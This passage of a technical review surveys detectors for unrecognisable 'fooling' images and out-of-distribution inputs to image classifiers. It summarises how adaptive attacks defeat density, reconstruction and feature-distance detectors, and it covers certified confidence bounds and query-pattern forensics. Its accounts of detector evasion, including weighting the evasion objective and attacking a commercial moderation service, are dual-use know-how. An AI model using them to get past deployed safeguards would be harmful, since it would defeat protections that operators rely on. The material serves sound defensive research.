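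Nearly all of this improvement seems to come from the classifier's features. The similarity alone scored 0.995, slightly better than the full method. When the flow received only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, the score was 0.994. In that version, the flow only measures how much noise the method added. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that the method does not beat similarity alone on these data sets.

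To test whether the flow could add anything, one experiment replaced the real similarities with random values that separated the two data sets only moderately well (AUROC 0.76). The full method raised this to 0.82. But the flow was trained on house numbers, and the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-10 photographs. The paradox does not arise in this direction, and the plain likelihood had already scored 0.997.

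### Testing the noise instead of the density

Signal in the Noise, the method of Bomatter and colleagues, uses more of the information in the latent space. A continuous flow can run backwards and turn an image into 3,072 numbers. If the image is ordinary and the flow is accurate, those numbers should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. The method checks this in four steps:

1. Run the flow backwards to convert the image into noise.
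2. Compare the sorted values with those expected from a bell curve, using a standard measure called the Anderson–Darling statistic.
3. Look for repeating patterns by calculating the strength of each frequency in the noise. For independent noise, the standard deviation of these strengths equals their mean. Patterns make it larger.
4. Convert both results into ranks among ordinary images, and use the more suspicious one.

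This method would catch the centre of the Gaussian in the earlier example, because a set of 3,072 zeros has none of the spread of a bell curve, even though it has the highest possible density. The method can also catch noise that lies at the right distance from the centre but contains a visible pattern, which a test of distance alone would miss. In this sense the results support the typical-set explanation. Unfamiliar images often convert to untypical noise, but density is too crude a summary to reveal it.

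The AUROC was 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for faces. Bomatter and colleagues also tested photographs damaged in 19 ways. The average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. An operator can set the false alarm rate using only ordinary images, even with an inaccurate flow, but such a flow will miss more unfamiliar images.

The flow fails to convert large areas of constant colour, such as plain backgrounds, into proper noise and leaves their shape visible. This happens even for CIFAR-10 photographs, so the first check sometimes flags ordinary images.

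### Dense noise and nearly blank images

The main experiments on these remedies used standard data sets and, in some cases, photographs or digits with added damage, but no optimised fooling images. Nalisnick and colleagues said explicitly that they were interested in common data sets not built to attack a model. The discussion of fooling images below is therefore inference.

Likelihood should easily reject static. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, it detected Gaussian noise added to real photographs with an AUROC of 1.00. Pure static is further from the training data, and Glow needed 15.773 bits per dimension to encode it. The counting argument given for PixelDefend shows that this high figure is partly a mathematical necessity. The newer method is a little worse at detecting Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 0.91.

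The same likelihood score rates blurred and reduced-contrast photographs as more normal than undamaged ones, with AUROCs of 0.20 and 0.19 respectively. It may therefore also accept nearly blank fooling images, such as those SPOOF makes by changing a few pixels of a black image.

By a rough calculation, a fooling image could be more probable under a generative model than a typical photograph. Under the CIFAR-10 Glow, a plain grey image needs about 1,800 bits, an average test photograph about 10,600, and random noise about 47 per pixel. SPOOF changed 3.62% of the pixels to fool ViT-B/16, which would be 37 pixels in an image of CIFAR-10's size. If each changed pixel needed as many bits as a pixel of noise, the whole image would need about 3,600 bits, or 1.2 bits per dimension. The changed pixels would also make their neighbours harder to predict, and a black background might need more bits than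 a grey one. But even if the changes needed three times as many bits, the image would need only 2.3 bits per dimension. That is still fewer than a typical photograph needs, so a detector that rejects only low densities would accept the image.

The typicality test should reject such an image because its density is too high, but it would not reject every meaningless image. Judging by Glow's averages, an image with static over about 19% of its area and plain grey elsewhere would need roughly 3.46 bits per dimension, the same as an ordinary photograph. The evolved patterns of Nguyen and colleagues, which have smooth shapes and repeated motifs, may also fall between blank images and static in density.

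A complexity correction could do better on both plain areas and static. PNG needs very few bits for plain areas and about 8 bits per dimension for static, so the model would need more bits than PNG for both. For ordinary photographs, PNG usually needs more bits than a good generative model. The correction's failures with the flow trained on faces are a reason to test this before relying on it.

Detectors that use reconstruction error may restore nearly blank images very easily, like the input of exactly 0 in the denoising example. DUO's sensitivity score might compensate for this, but images of house numbers and faces provide little evidence either way. The entropy adjustment uses features from ResNet-152, a classifier in the same family as the ResNet-50 that SPOOF fooled. A fooling image might therefore also have features similar to those of the training images and receive little noise.

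Signal in the Noise might reject nearly blank images because it handles plain backgrounds poorly. Bomatter and colleagues want to correct this fault, since it also causes false alarms on real photographs. The correction could make nearly blank fooling images harder to detect, unless the corrected flow still converts them into atypical noise.

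## Does rejection hold when an attacker optimises against the detector?

Unlike ordinary pictures of house numbers or faces, an attacker's images can be designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows that a system rejects improbable images can search for one that fools the classifier and also has a high density under the generative model. On altered photographs, such searches have defeated most of the detectors that researchers have tried them on, including some that caught nearly every attack designed without the detector in mind. There is much less evidence on unrecognisable images.

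### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier, unaware that there is a detector.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows every detail of the classifier and the detector, and attacks both together.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the developers built and trained the detector but does not have the trained version, and so practises on a home-made copy.

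Catching images from a zero-knowledge attack, which is made without knowledge of the detector, is weak evidence of security. It shows that fooling the classifier tends to leave traces when the attacker doesn't try to avoid them. Only an attack that includes the detector in its objective can test whether an attacker could avoid these traces.

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack may have missed one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true worst-case error and the error that the attack finds. The paper suggests judging a test by whether it would have found harmful inputs if there were any.

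### Density thresholds

Uesato and colleagues tested a threshold on the density from PixelCNN, the model behind PixelDefend. They set the threshold at 4.68 bits per dimension, which rejects 1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They then altered photographs by up to 8 brightness levels per value to make a classifier mislabel them. The threshold caught 99.7% of the altered photographs when the attack ignored PixelCNN, and none when the attack also tried to raise the density. PixelCNN gave the undetected photographs higher probabilities than the originals.

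This is probably because density models assign higher density to simpler images. Lu and colleagues reversed Glow's ranking of house numbers and photographs by adding noise of about 1.6 levels, so an attacker allowed changes of up to 8 levels has plenty of room to fool the classifier and also raise the density by smoothing away fine texture.

Uesato and colleagues also attacked PixelDefend's repair step. Its developers had noted that gradients vanish as they pass back through the long repair process, which makes the whole system hard to attack with gradient methods. Uesato and colleagues instead used a gradient-free search that estimates the effect of small random changes. Accuracy fell to about 10%, compared with 75% under an attack prepared on the undefended classifier. They also ran the search on an adversarially trained classifier with no generative model. Only 0.2% of images yielded errors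 that the ordinary gradient attack had missed, so that classifier's accuracy of 47%, though below PixelDefend's 75%, looks genuine.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, and all ten failed against attackers who knew how they worked. One detector estimates density from the outputs of a classifier's last hidden layer. It compares a new image's outputs with those of training images that have the same label, and rejects the image if too few are close. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attackers who did not try to evade it, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the photographs they came from.

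On MNIST the same detector did catch attackers who ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then succeeded in reaching a density above that of half the training digits, but the average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice it. Attackers did just as well without access to the detector itself, using their own copy built from 5% of the training data that the defender had not used.

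Carlini and Wagner also studied a detector based on principal components, the main directions in which the data vary. It clearly separated adversarial MNIST digits from real ones. They traced the difference to the border of the image, which is almost always black in real digits but usually not in adversarial ones. An attacker can avoid this difference by leaving the border unchanged. A density model trained on MNIST could easily depend on the same quirk of the data set.

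### Reconstruction thresholds

MagNet's developers claimed security only against attackers who know the classifier but not the autoencoders. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* shows that MagNet fails even against these attackers. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders, made adversarial examples that passed all of them, and tested these examples on a MagNet with 16 other autoencoders. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST digits and on every CIFAR-10 photograph. MagNet increased the average length of the change from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

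Uesato and colleagues defeated a different autoencoder, which cleaned up images before classification and had won a competition for defences. On ImageNet, the classifier was 75% accurate on the cleaned images when the attacks were prepared on the classifier alone. Accuracy was 0% when the attack treated the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network.

These failures are weaker evidence about an autoencoder with a very short code, because at least one of MagNet's autoencoders does not compress the image.

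### Starting from unfamiliar images

All of these attacks began with a real photograph or digit. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) instead began with images from outside the training distribution, including Gaussian noise, and altered them until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave them a chosen label. They tested two detectors. The first, ODIN, softens the classifier's probabilities, alters the image slightly and then applies a confidence threshold. The second is a classifier trained to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when given artificial images close to the training data. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each detector missed, at thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary photographs.

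| Starting images | ODIN, changes up to 8 levels | ODIN, up to 16 levels | Even-spread classifier, up to 8 levels | Even-spread classifier, up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

The last row is the closest to fooling examples, since noise altered by 16 levels out of 256 still looks like noise. ODIN appears to detect it well, but with a different classifier it missed close to 100% of the optimised noise. The even-spread classifier never approached a 100% miss rate, even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on changes to the input. They suspect that its gradients gave the attack too little information, in which case its success may be partly due to obscured gradients.

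Protection around real images does not necessarily extend to other images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 22.9% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs but to 87.9% of altered noise images. A digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to digits gave the chosen label to 0.6% of altered digits and 79.0% of altered noise images. These results did not violate the guarantee, which did not cover noise. Neither detector uses a density model, so the results do not directly test one.

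Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, using only its output probabilities. They started with 30 harmless images (digits, clothing and noise) and got the service to assign each one to all four of its objectionable categories after about 3,000 queries on average.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests a detector that models a density, but only over a classifier's features. The paper's fooling images are far from real photographs, yet a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labels them confidently, and a confidence threshold detected none. The detector, which measures Mahalanobis distance from the features of ordinary photographs, detected them all with a 5% false alarm rate. When the attack also optimised against that distance, even with a small weight, detection fell to 0% and the attack still succeeded every time. One variant of the detector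 seemed to resist only because its threshold was set on training images, and it wrongly flagged 77% of new photographs.

That detector works almost exactly like the latent test in the Gaussian mixture autoencoder, so the latent test alone would probably offer little protection against an adaptive attack.

### What changes when the image must be unrecognisable

An attacker making a fooling image has far more images to search than one altering a real photograph, because a fooling image can differ from every real image by any amount. But the attacker altering a photograph has the advantage of starting with an image that has ordinary density and low reconstruction error. Someone making a fooling image must either start with an image the detector rejects and change it until the detector accepts it, or start with a real image and destroy its content without causing the detector to reject it.

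A counting argument proves that an attacker who starts from dense random static and changes each value by at most 4 brightness levels can almost never reach an image that passes the PixelCNN threshold, however good the search. At most $2^{4.68 \times 3072}$ images can pass, and each has at most $9^{3072}$ images within 4 levels of it in every value. Together these make up fewer than one in $10^{138}$ of all possible images. For changes of 5 levels or more, the same calculation gives a number larger than the total number of images, so the argument gives no guarantee.

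However, an attacker can use a nearly blank image instead of static. The estimate for SPOOF suggested that such an image could easily need fewer bits than a photograph, and so have a higher density. A detector could also reject unusually high densities, but an attacker can then aim for the middle of the range, as Carlini and Wagner did with digits and Mackowiak and colleagues did with photographs. A density threshold therefore limits how complex an accepted image can be, but does not require it to show anything. Current models do not give low density to everything that people find meaningless, so an image can be unrecognisable and still have high density.

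Reconstruction through a short code is more promising, because an accepted image must then lie close to something that the decoder can draw.

### Ghosh and colleagues' security claim

Ghosh and colleagues say that using both thresholds makes their method secure against attackers who know the whole system, a claim MagNet's developers never made for theirs. They add that such an attacker is strong because they do not hide gradients. As evidence, they report that all their own attacks on the complete system failed.

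The steep penalties for exceeding a threshold in those attacks weaken this evidence. Carlini and Wagner warn against objectives whose values range over several orders of magnitude, because no fixed balance between the attacker's goals then works and the search rarely succeeds. In the earlier illustration, a noise image has a squared error of 261 and the threshold is 7, so the error is 37 times the threshold. With an exponent of 4, the penalty starts at nearly 2 million and has to fall to about 1.

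A detector can look robust because the attack used to test it is weak. Carlini and Wagner found this with a detector that switches off random parts of the classifier and checks whether its answers stay the same. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. After they rewrote the attack's objective, it succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

How the attacker balances fooling the classifier against evading the detector matters just as much. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector that combines a classifier's scores with probes of its decision boundary and a check that the classifier's answers stay consistent when the image is transformed. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted, with the detector's threshold set to give 5% false alarms. Each column shows results for a different weight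 that the attack places on evading the detector.

| Classifier | Weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 21.6 |

With a better weight than 4, the adaptive attack succeeds on 86% to 99% of images. If 4 had been the only weight tested, the detector would have looked fairly robust, and on ResNet-50 the adaptive attack would have looked much less effective than one that ignored the detector.

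Another recent test did find a conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measures whether a classifier's decision stays the same when the image changes slightly. As the attack put more weight on stability, the detector stopped flagging it, but it also fooled the classifier less often. At the heaviest weight, only 6% to 9% of attempts still changed the label. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar conflict. However, the paper does not claim robustness, because it tested only one kind of adaptive objective.

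The fooling test on the Gaussian mixture autoencoder was too weak by Uesato and colleagues' standard, because the search usually failed to find even the real digits that the model accepts. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on this model, so its security is largely untested.

The argument for this model's security is still better than for MagNet or a PixelCNN threshold, at least on MNIST. A developer could look for bad pictures by decoding codes from each cluster. By a standard bound on covering a ball with smaller balls, $5^{10}$ codes, or about 10 million, are enough to put every accepted code for a digit within half an acceptance radius of a checked one. Software could screen that many pictures. The argument weakens quickly as the images become more varied. For the 32-number codes that Ghosh and colleagues used for house numbers, the same bound gives $5^{32}$, or about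 $2 \times 10^{22}$, which is far too many to screen.

### A provable limit on confidence

A mathematical guarantee does not depend on how well anyone searches. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtain one by combining an ordinary classifier with two density models, one for ordinary images, $p_{\text{in}}$, and one for everything else, $p_{\text{out}}$. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's softmax probability and there are $M$ classes, the combined probability is

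$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar inputs to ordinary ones, which the paper sets to 1. The formula resembles Smyth's "unknown" state but divides the probability of being unknown equally among the classes. This changes the confidence in the predicted class without changing which class is predicted.

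To find the limit, let $r = p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and assume the worst about the classifier, that $q(y \mid x) = 1$. Then

$$p(y \mid x) \le \frac{1}{M} \cdot \frac{1 + Mr/\lambda}{1 + r/\lambda}$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, confidence can reach 99.9% when $r$ is 1,000, but only 55% when $r$ is 1 and 10.9% when $r$ is 0.01. The softmax scores have almost no effect on confidence when $r$ is small.

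The remaining step is to make $r$ small far from the data. Meinke and Hein model each density as a mixture of 100 Gaussians directly in image space, and require every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$. Both densities approach zero far from the data, but $p_{\text{in}}$ does so much faster because its Gaussians are narrower. In one dimension, suppose each density is a single Gaussian centred on 0, with standard deviation 1 for $p_{\text{in}}$ and 2 for $p_{\text{out}}$. At $x = 5$ the ratio is about 0.00017, which caps confidence at 10.02%. As the distance grows, the cap approaches $1/M$, even for a ReLU network whose own confidence tends to 100% in the same direction.

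Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian mixtures because nobody can control the density that a variational autoencoder or a normalising flow assigns to inputs far from its training data. The guarantee therefore depends on a much cruder generative model than either of these.

They also derive a limit for a whole neighbourhood. Take all images within distance $R$ of some image $x_0$. By the triangle inequality, each of them is at least $u_k = \max(0,\ d(x_0, \mu_k) - R)$ from the centre $\mu_k$ of an "ordinary" Gaussian, and at most $v_l = d(x_0, \nu_l) + R$ from the centre $\nu_l$ of an "everything else" Gaussian. The ratio anywhere in the neighbourhood is therefore at most

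$$b = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-u_k^2/2\sigma_k^2}}{\sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-v_l^2/2\theta_l^2}}$$

where $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_l$ are the weights of the Gaussians and $\sigma_k$ and $\theta_l$ their widths. Putting $b$ in place of $r$ limits the confidence that any attacker can reach there.

### Optimised static inside the guaranteed regions

For each data set, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest neighbourhood around each one where their model's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times chance, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched the same neighbourhoods for images that would fool other detectors, using 500 steps from each of 50 starting points. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for the plain noise and for the optimised images.

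| Detector | Plain static | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier's confidence | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Mahalanobis distance in features | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Training on unfamiliar photographs | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Training on optimised unfamiliar photographs | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Meinke and Hein's model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Four detectors separated plain static from photographs almost perfectly, but ranked every optimised image as more normal than the photographs. This is the clearest evidence that tests on random noise reveal very little about how well a detector catches fooling examples. The guaranteed model was about as accurate as the standard classifier, with error rates of 5.8% and 5.6% respectively on ordinary photographs.

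The fifth row is a version of Hein and colleagues' training on optimised noise that starts from varied small photographs from the web. When Meinke and Hein instead trained from uniform noise and let each pixel change by up to 0.3, as in the original method, the attack found images that received higher confidence than the median photograph in 64.5% of the CIFAR-10 neighbourhoods. These neighbourhoods are large and differ in shape from the region searched in training, so the best of the retraining methods also fails when the attacker searches outside that region.

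### Where the guarantee is silent

The distance result is of limited use for images because pixel values are bounded, so a valid image may never be far enough away for it to apply. The neighbourhood result applies to images, but Meinke and Hein calculated it only around random noise. Confidence may also be low elsewhere, but the limit on it has to be calculated for each new region.

Nearly blank images are the obvious gap. A plain grey image is close to the average photograph, where a Gaussian mixture tends to give a high density, so the limit there could be close to 100%. SPOOF changes scattered pixels, which would move the image further away because the distance measure heavily penalises patterns that are rare in photographs, such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Whether these changes move the image far enough is untested.

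The model also gives low confidence to some familiar images. It gave less than 11% confidence to 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, so a threshold at that level would reject 5.3% of them. Allowing for this overlap, the guarantee alone implies an AUROC of at least 0.947 on the CIFAR-10 neighbourhoods, a little below the measured 1.000. MNIST had no overlap, since the lowest confidence on any test digit was 33%.

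### Later guarantees and robust training

Some researchers have continued to pursue guarantees, which *TriScore* and the other recent evaluations above do not offer. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) aims for certified detection of unfamiliar inputs that an attacker has altered. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) uses smoothing to make detection robust.

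In its best-known form, smoothing averages a score between 0 and 1 over many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average cannot change abruptly. If it is $g(x)$ for one image, then for an image at distance $\delta$ it is at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(g(x)) + \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $t$. If the average confidence on a meaningless image is 10%, a change of length $\sigma$ can raise it to 39% at most.

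This guarantee works for faint changes spread across an image but not for sparse ones. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, switching a single colour value from 0 to 1 is a change of length $4\sigma$, which raises the limit from 10% to 99.7%. Altering one value this way leaves almost no guarantee, and SPOOF alters many values.

Training against attacks covers more kinds of change, but it doesn't prove that the detector will hold. Sehwag and colleagues added a background class and trained on optimised versions of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. This cut the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet photographs from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on a different photograph collection, VOC12, cut it to 15.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1 percentage point with one extra collection and 3.1 points with four. Sehwag and colleagues regard robustness against all unfamiliar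 inputs as the main unsolved problem.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also trains against attacks, but without a large collection of unfamiliar images. It covers attacks on both ordinary and unfamiliar images. Attacks on ordinary images matter for any system that can refuse an input, because an attacker may want it to reject a legible digit rather than accept static.

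## Can a detector tell a fooling example from a natural unfamiliar input?

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* mentions three ways to handle an input that a system has refused: reject it, ask a person to check it, or adapt to the new data. The right choice depends on where the input came from. If a digit reader keeps refusing a style of handwriting it has never seen, the operator should collect examples and retrain it. If somebody is sending it optimised static, the operator should look for the sender. Retraining on the static as if it were a new kind of handwriting would let the attacker choose some of the training data.

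Nguyen and colleagues give the example of somebody presenting white noise to a security system in place of a face, fingerprint or voice. They suggest this could be especially harmful because bystanders might not realise that anyone was trying to deceive the system.

### Nine fooling examples in 18,900 rejections

Fooling examples are probably much rarer than natural unfamiliar inputs, which makes them hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose a system receives a million inputs in the proportions below, which are invented for illustration.

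| Input | Number received | Share rejected | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 989,990 | 1% | 9,900 |
| Natural unfamiliar | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Fooling example | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The detector rejects about 18,900 inputs, and only one in 2,100 of them is a fooling example. An investigator checking 50 a day would need more than a year to check them all.

A second test could shorten the list. If it flagged 90% of the fooling examples and 1% of the other rejected inputs, the investigator would have about 197 inputs to check, 8 of them fooling examples. For half of the flagged inputs to be fooling examples, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.04% of the others. A test can have an AUROC close to 1 and still wrongly flag a much larger share.

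### Why low density cannot settle it

Let $F$ stand for "fooling example" and $N$ for "natural unfamiliar input". By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is a fooling example are

$$\frac{p(F \mid x)}{p(N \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid F)}{p(x \mid N)} \cdot \frac{p(F)}{p(N)}$$

The formula does not include the density of $x$ under the training data. That density helps to decide whether an input is ordinary, but a photograph of an unknown object and a fooling image can both have a density near zero. In the example above, the last fraction is 1/1,000, so an image would have to be 1,000 times as probable among fooling examples as among natural unfamiliar inputs to make the odds even.

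A detector would need to estimate both $p(x \mid N)$ and $p(x \mid F)$. Smyth's "unknown" state for spacecraft antennas used one uniform density for all unknown causes, so it could not tell them apart. A generative model trained on a very broad collection of photographs might approximate $p(x \mid N)$. It would give dense static a tiny probability, which would correctly suggest that static is not a photograph of an unknown object.

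However, natural unfamiliar inputs also include corrupted files and the output of broken cameras. A camera with a covered lens and a few faulty pixels produces a nearly black image with isolated bright points, much like the images SPOOF makes. The other density, $p(x \mid F)$, depends on the attacker's method, which the attacker can change.

The alternative is to look for evidence of how the input was made, either in the image itself or in records of how it reached the system.

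### High confidence combined with low density

An attacker usually tries to raise the classifier's confidence, so an image with low density and very high confidence seems suspicious. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* provides some support for this. The table shows the AUROC of two scores for distinguishing ordinary images from adversarial examples and from natural unfamiliar images. An image is suspect in the first row if the classifier's confidence is low, and in the second if a slight change to the image changes the classifier's decision.

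| Score | Adversarial, changes up to 2 levels | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.841 | 0.844 |

The adversarial examples nearly always received higher confidence than ordinary images (an AUROC of 0.023), while the natural unfamiliar images usually received lower confidence. Both kinds tended to have unstable decisions, so an image with high confidence and an unstable decision is more likely to be an adversarial example. Mahalanobis distance seems less useful for telling them apart, since its AUROC was almost the same for the strongest adversarial examples (0.88) as for house numbers (0.889). The attacks altered real photographs rather than producing fooling images, and they did not try to evade the detector.

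Some natural images also receive high confidence. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a collection of them called ImageNet-O. Its creators took photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, removed those showing any of the usual 1,000 classes, and kept the ones to which ResNet-50 gave high confidence. They then selected good examples by hand, without altering any pixels. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) takes a similar approach with EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates and labels objects in a scene. Some of its photographs show objects that belong to none of the network's categories but that it still labels with high confidence. Even the solid green square that a ResNet-50 labelled a plane with 99% confidence needed no optimisation, and a camera pointed at a green wall could produce something similar.

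Ordinary inputs that the detector rejects by mistake are a bigger problem. In Wang and colleagues' test, a digit reader gave maximum confidence to about 1.1% of unfamiliar characters and 53% of real digits. If the same percentages applied to the 18,900 rejected inputs, and all nine fooling examples also received maximum confidence, selecting the inputs with maximum confidence would leave about 100 natural unfamiliar inputs and 5,200 ordinary ones. Only about one in 600 of the selected inputs would be a fooling example. An attacker can also avoid being selected by stopping the search for a fooling example at a more typical level of confidence.

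### Disagreement between networks

A fooling image is often tailored to the network used to make it. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool one of two networks with the same design, the other often gave them a different label. Even when the labels matched, the targeted network was more confident 96.6% of the time on ImageNet and 92.2% on MNIST. An operator could therefore keep a second network private and look for images that only the public one labels confidently.

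Natural unfamiliar images can also make networks disagree. Karunanayake and colleagues describe HyperGAN, a model that generates the weights of many different networks. Its developers use disagreement among these networks to detect both adversarial examples and natural unfamiliar inputs. Karunanayake and colleagues favour handling both with a single method because it is simpler to build and maintain. That is a good reason to reject both with one method, but a score that rises for both does not distinguish between them.

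Selecting images by confidence also creates a misleading difference between networks. If an operator examines only natural images to which the public network gave very high confidence, a second network will tend to be less confident about them, even though nobody optimised them, because some received their high confidence partly by chance. The fair comparison is therefore between fooling images and natural images that received equally high confidence. Attackers can also optimise against several networks at once, as Nguyen and colleagues did with an average of three.

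### Uncertainty measures

A classifier can be uncertain because an image is ambiguous, like a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, or because the image is unlike the training data, so the data provide little evidence about the right answer. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, try to separately measure the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar images.

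They use dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and pass the same image through the network $T$ times. If $p_t$ is the set of class probabilities from pass $t$ and $\bar p$ is their average, the score is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability. The score $I$ estimates the mutual information between the label and the network's weights. It is high when individual passes give confident but conflicting predictions. The table gives simplified examples, in nats.

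| Image | Class probabilities over many passes | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | 50% for 1 and 50% for 7 on every pass | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar image | 100% for 1 on half the passes, 100% for 7 on the rest | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Successful fooling image | 100% for 2 on every pass | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information can therefore help avoid flagging ambiguous digits as fooling examples. But it cannot exceed the entropy of the network's average prediction, so an attack that makes that prediction confident enough also forces the mutual information down.

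Smith and Gal tested mutual information and entropy on photographs of cats and dogs. They compared adversarial examples with a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs with random noise added. Across three attacks at two strengths, the AUROC was between 0.529 and 0.728 for mutual information and between 0.048 and 0.480 for entropy. Including the noisy photographs was a good choice because a useful detector should not flag harmless noise. However, the test did not include unfamiliar objects or fooling images.

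Another of their experiments shows that an image can have high mutual information without being an attack. They blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels produced unnatural images with high mutual information, although nobody had optimised them to mislead the network. Averaging the codes in an autoencoder's latent space produced ambiguous but more realistic digits, which had high entropy but low mutual information.

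Mutual information can also fail to flag meaningless images. Smith and Gal searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder and found a meaningless image that the network confidently labelled a 2. It came from one of several regions where the network was wrongly certain. Combining several separately trained dropout networks raised the uncertainty in some of these regions.

### The relabelling search

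Ghosh and colleagues treat a rejected image as a fooling example if their search for a better code finds none that passes both thresholds.

This rule could help remove ordinary inputs that the detector rejected by mistake. If the search succeeded as often as it did on rejected MNIST digits (110 of 181), the rule would remove about 6,000 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs in the base-rate example, or fewer if the thresholds excluded some of them. Even if it removed all 9,900, the list of rejected inputs would still contain 9 fooling examples and 9,000 natural unfamiliar inputs.

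The rule has no category for natural unfamiliar inputs. A decoder trained on digits cannot draw a shirt, so the rule would classify a picture of a shirt as a fooling example. It might also label the letter O as a zero, because the decoder can draw something very similar.

The size of the remaining reconstruction error might help distinguish some fooling examples from natural unfamiliar inputs. Dense static differs from every digit at hundreds of pixels, while a handwritten letter has thin strokes on a black background and should have a much smaller error. But a nearly blank fooling image could have about the same error as a letter.

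### Patterns in an attacker's queries

Some attacks leave evidence in the system's records. The SPOOF attack of Gupta and colleagues makes at least 50,000 queries for each fooling image, and each query differs from the best image so far in at most one colour value out of about 150,000. Two independent photographs would almost never be that similar, so a long series of such queries would be strong evidence of a search for a fooling image.

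Other searches are harder to spot because consecutive queries need not be near-copies. The method in *Fooling machine learning models* (Hu and Pang, 2025) allows up to 25,000 queries per image, but it searches the codes of an image generator, and changing a code can alter the whole picture. An operator might still notice the number of queries from one account, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts.

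The biggest gap is that an attacker may not need to query the system at all. The classifiers that SPOOF fooled have public weights, so anyone can run the search on a private copy and submit only the finished image. An attacker without an exact copy could still use the fooling images that also work on other networks.

Harmless sources can also send long series of similar images. For example, a fixed camera may send thousands of nearly identical frames of an empty room. Sensor noise usually changes many pixels slightly from one frame to the next, whereas SPOOF changes only one value. But an attacker could disguise the search by adding faint noise to every query, although the noise would make the classifier's responses harder to interpret.

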